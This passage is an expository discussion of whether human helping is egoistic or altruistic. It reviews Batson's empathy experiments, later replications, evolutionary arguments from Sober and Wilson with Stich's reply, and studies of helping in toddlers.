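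Like most experiments of their time, these were small. William McAuliffe and colleagues (2018) ran a larger one online with 680 people, and stated their hypotheses and methods in advance. They confirmed that people who feel more empathy help more. Egoists accept that too, so the result does little to settle why these people help.

McAuliffe and colleagues also found that telling people to imagine a victim's feelings may hardly increase their empathy, while telling them to stay objective lowers it. Many earlier experiments told their comparison groups to stay objective, so they may have compared ordinary sympathy with suppressed sympathy. That is still a comparison of more empathy with less, but perhaps researchers should have asked why people who are trying to be detached choose not to help when they can easily avoid it.

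### Were the egoists retrofitting?

The egoists' list of selfish rewards grew much as lists of instincts and drives had grown earlier in the century. When one reward failed to explain why people help, somebody proposed another. Judging only by the sequence of proposals, an observer might reasonably suspect that the egoists would always find another reward to propose.

But most of the additions were ordinary hypotheses. Relief from distress and fear of blame were familiar ideas long before Batson tested them, so nobody had invented them to fit his results. Cialdini's mood explanation came later, but it implied that a placebo would change how much people helped, which nobody would have expected from the experiment with Elaine alone. It is acceptable to propose a reward after seeing the behaviour if the proposal also names a new situation where the reward would make a difference. The idea that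 people can't forget a victim began as a way to defend egoism against a contrary result, but it became acceptable once Stocks and colleagues could test it.

The experiments count against these specific explanations much more than against egoism in general. Batson argued for altruism by eliminating egoistic explanations, which works only if the list of alternatives is complete. Brunero (2002), in *Evolution, Altruism and “Internal Reward” Explanations*, reports that Sober and Wilson thought social psychology had failed to prove altruism because someone can always propose another internal reward.

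A person may also help for one reward when another is removed. Suppose a woman would help Janet either to avoid blame or to avoid guilt, and either motive is strong enough alone. She will still help to avoid guilt when her answer is secret, and to avoid blame when she has an excuse that would relieve her guilt. An experiment that removes only one of these motives would therefore not reduce her helping, even though both are selfish. Batson thought no known combination of selfish motives could explain all of his results. He may be right, because the combination would also have to explain the results of the tests of relief, mood and joy, but removing one reward at a time is not a very good way to find out.

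Sober and Wilson gave an evolutionary argument for altruism. Parents need to notice when their children are in danger and act. Suppose a father's direct concern for his child would fail to move him in 5 per cent of emergencies, and his own distress would also fail in 5 per cent. If the two fail independently, a father with both motives does nothing in only 0.25 per cent of emergencies. Natural selection should therefore favour parents who have an ultimate desire for their children's welfare as well as a dislike of distress. The philosopher Stephen Stich objected that selection could have made a purely selfish parent just as reliable, for example by giving him an unshakeable belief that he will feel terrible if his child comes to harm. The evolutionary argument makes altruism more plausible, but it doesn't prove that parents are altruistic.

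### What an egoist can still say

Batson's sealed envelopes kept helping secret from other people, but many people believe that a supernatural being sees what they do and may punish them for it. If they also think this being minds more when they refuse someone they pity, fear of divine punishment would explain why they help in secret. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that nobody has systematically tested this explanation. It should be fairly easy to test, since it predicts that secret helping will depend much less on empathy among people who don't believe in such a being.

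Showing that egoism is false wouldn't show that altruism is true. Butler noticed that a man bent on revenge may ruin himself to hurt an enemy, which benefits neither of them. Someone may also help because she has an ultimate desire to be fair, or to follow her community's rules. Some helping may have no goal, as when a man holds a door open without thinking, like a heavily trained rat pressing its lever. Filip Gęsiarz and Molly Crockett (2015) argue that people sometimes help out of habits formed when others rewarded them for helping, or because natural selection built the response in.

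Past rewards may also have taught people to want others to be happy, but this does not mean that people want it in order to get a reward. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on egoism, an egoist could try to show that such desires fade once the rewards stop, but there is little evidence of this.

Felix Warneken and Michael Tomasello's experiments with small children give a little evidence the other way. Children of 18 months will cross a room to hand back a clothes peg that an adult has dropped, without being rewarded, even if they have to stop playing with a new toy. In a 2008 study of 20-month-olds, children who had received rewards for helping went on to help less. Their parents may have praised them for helping at home, so the experiments don't show that the desire to help is innate. But anyone who claims that toddlers help in order to get something has to explain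 why rewards made them help less.

An egoist can always reply that people help for the satisfaction of helping. A more precise version of this claim would be testable in principle. Suppose a woman could either take Elaine's shocks and then forget having done so, or leave and later believe, falsely, that she had taken them. If she wanted only to feel satisfied afterwards, she should leave. If she stays, the egoist can answer that she found it unpleasant, at the moment of choosing, to think of Elaine in pain. But this is no longer the claim that people aim at their own future pleasure. Most people would call her an altruist if the thought of Elaine's pain troubled her so much that she took the shocks herself and gave up any chance of feeling good about it later.
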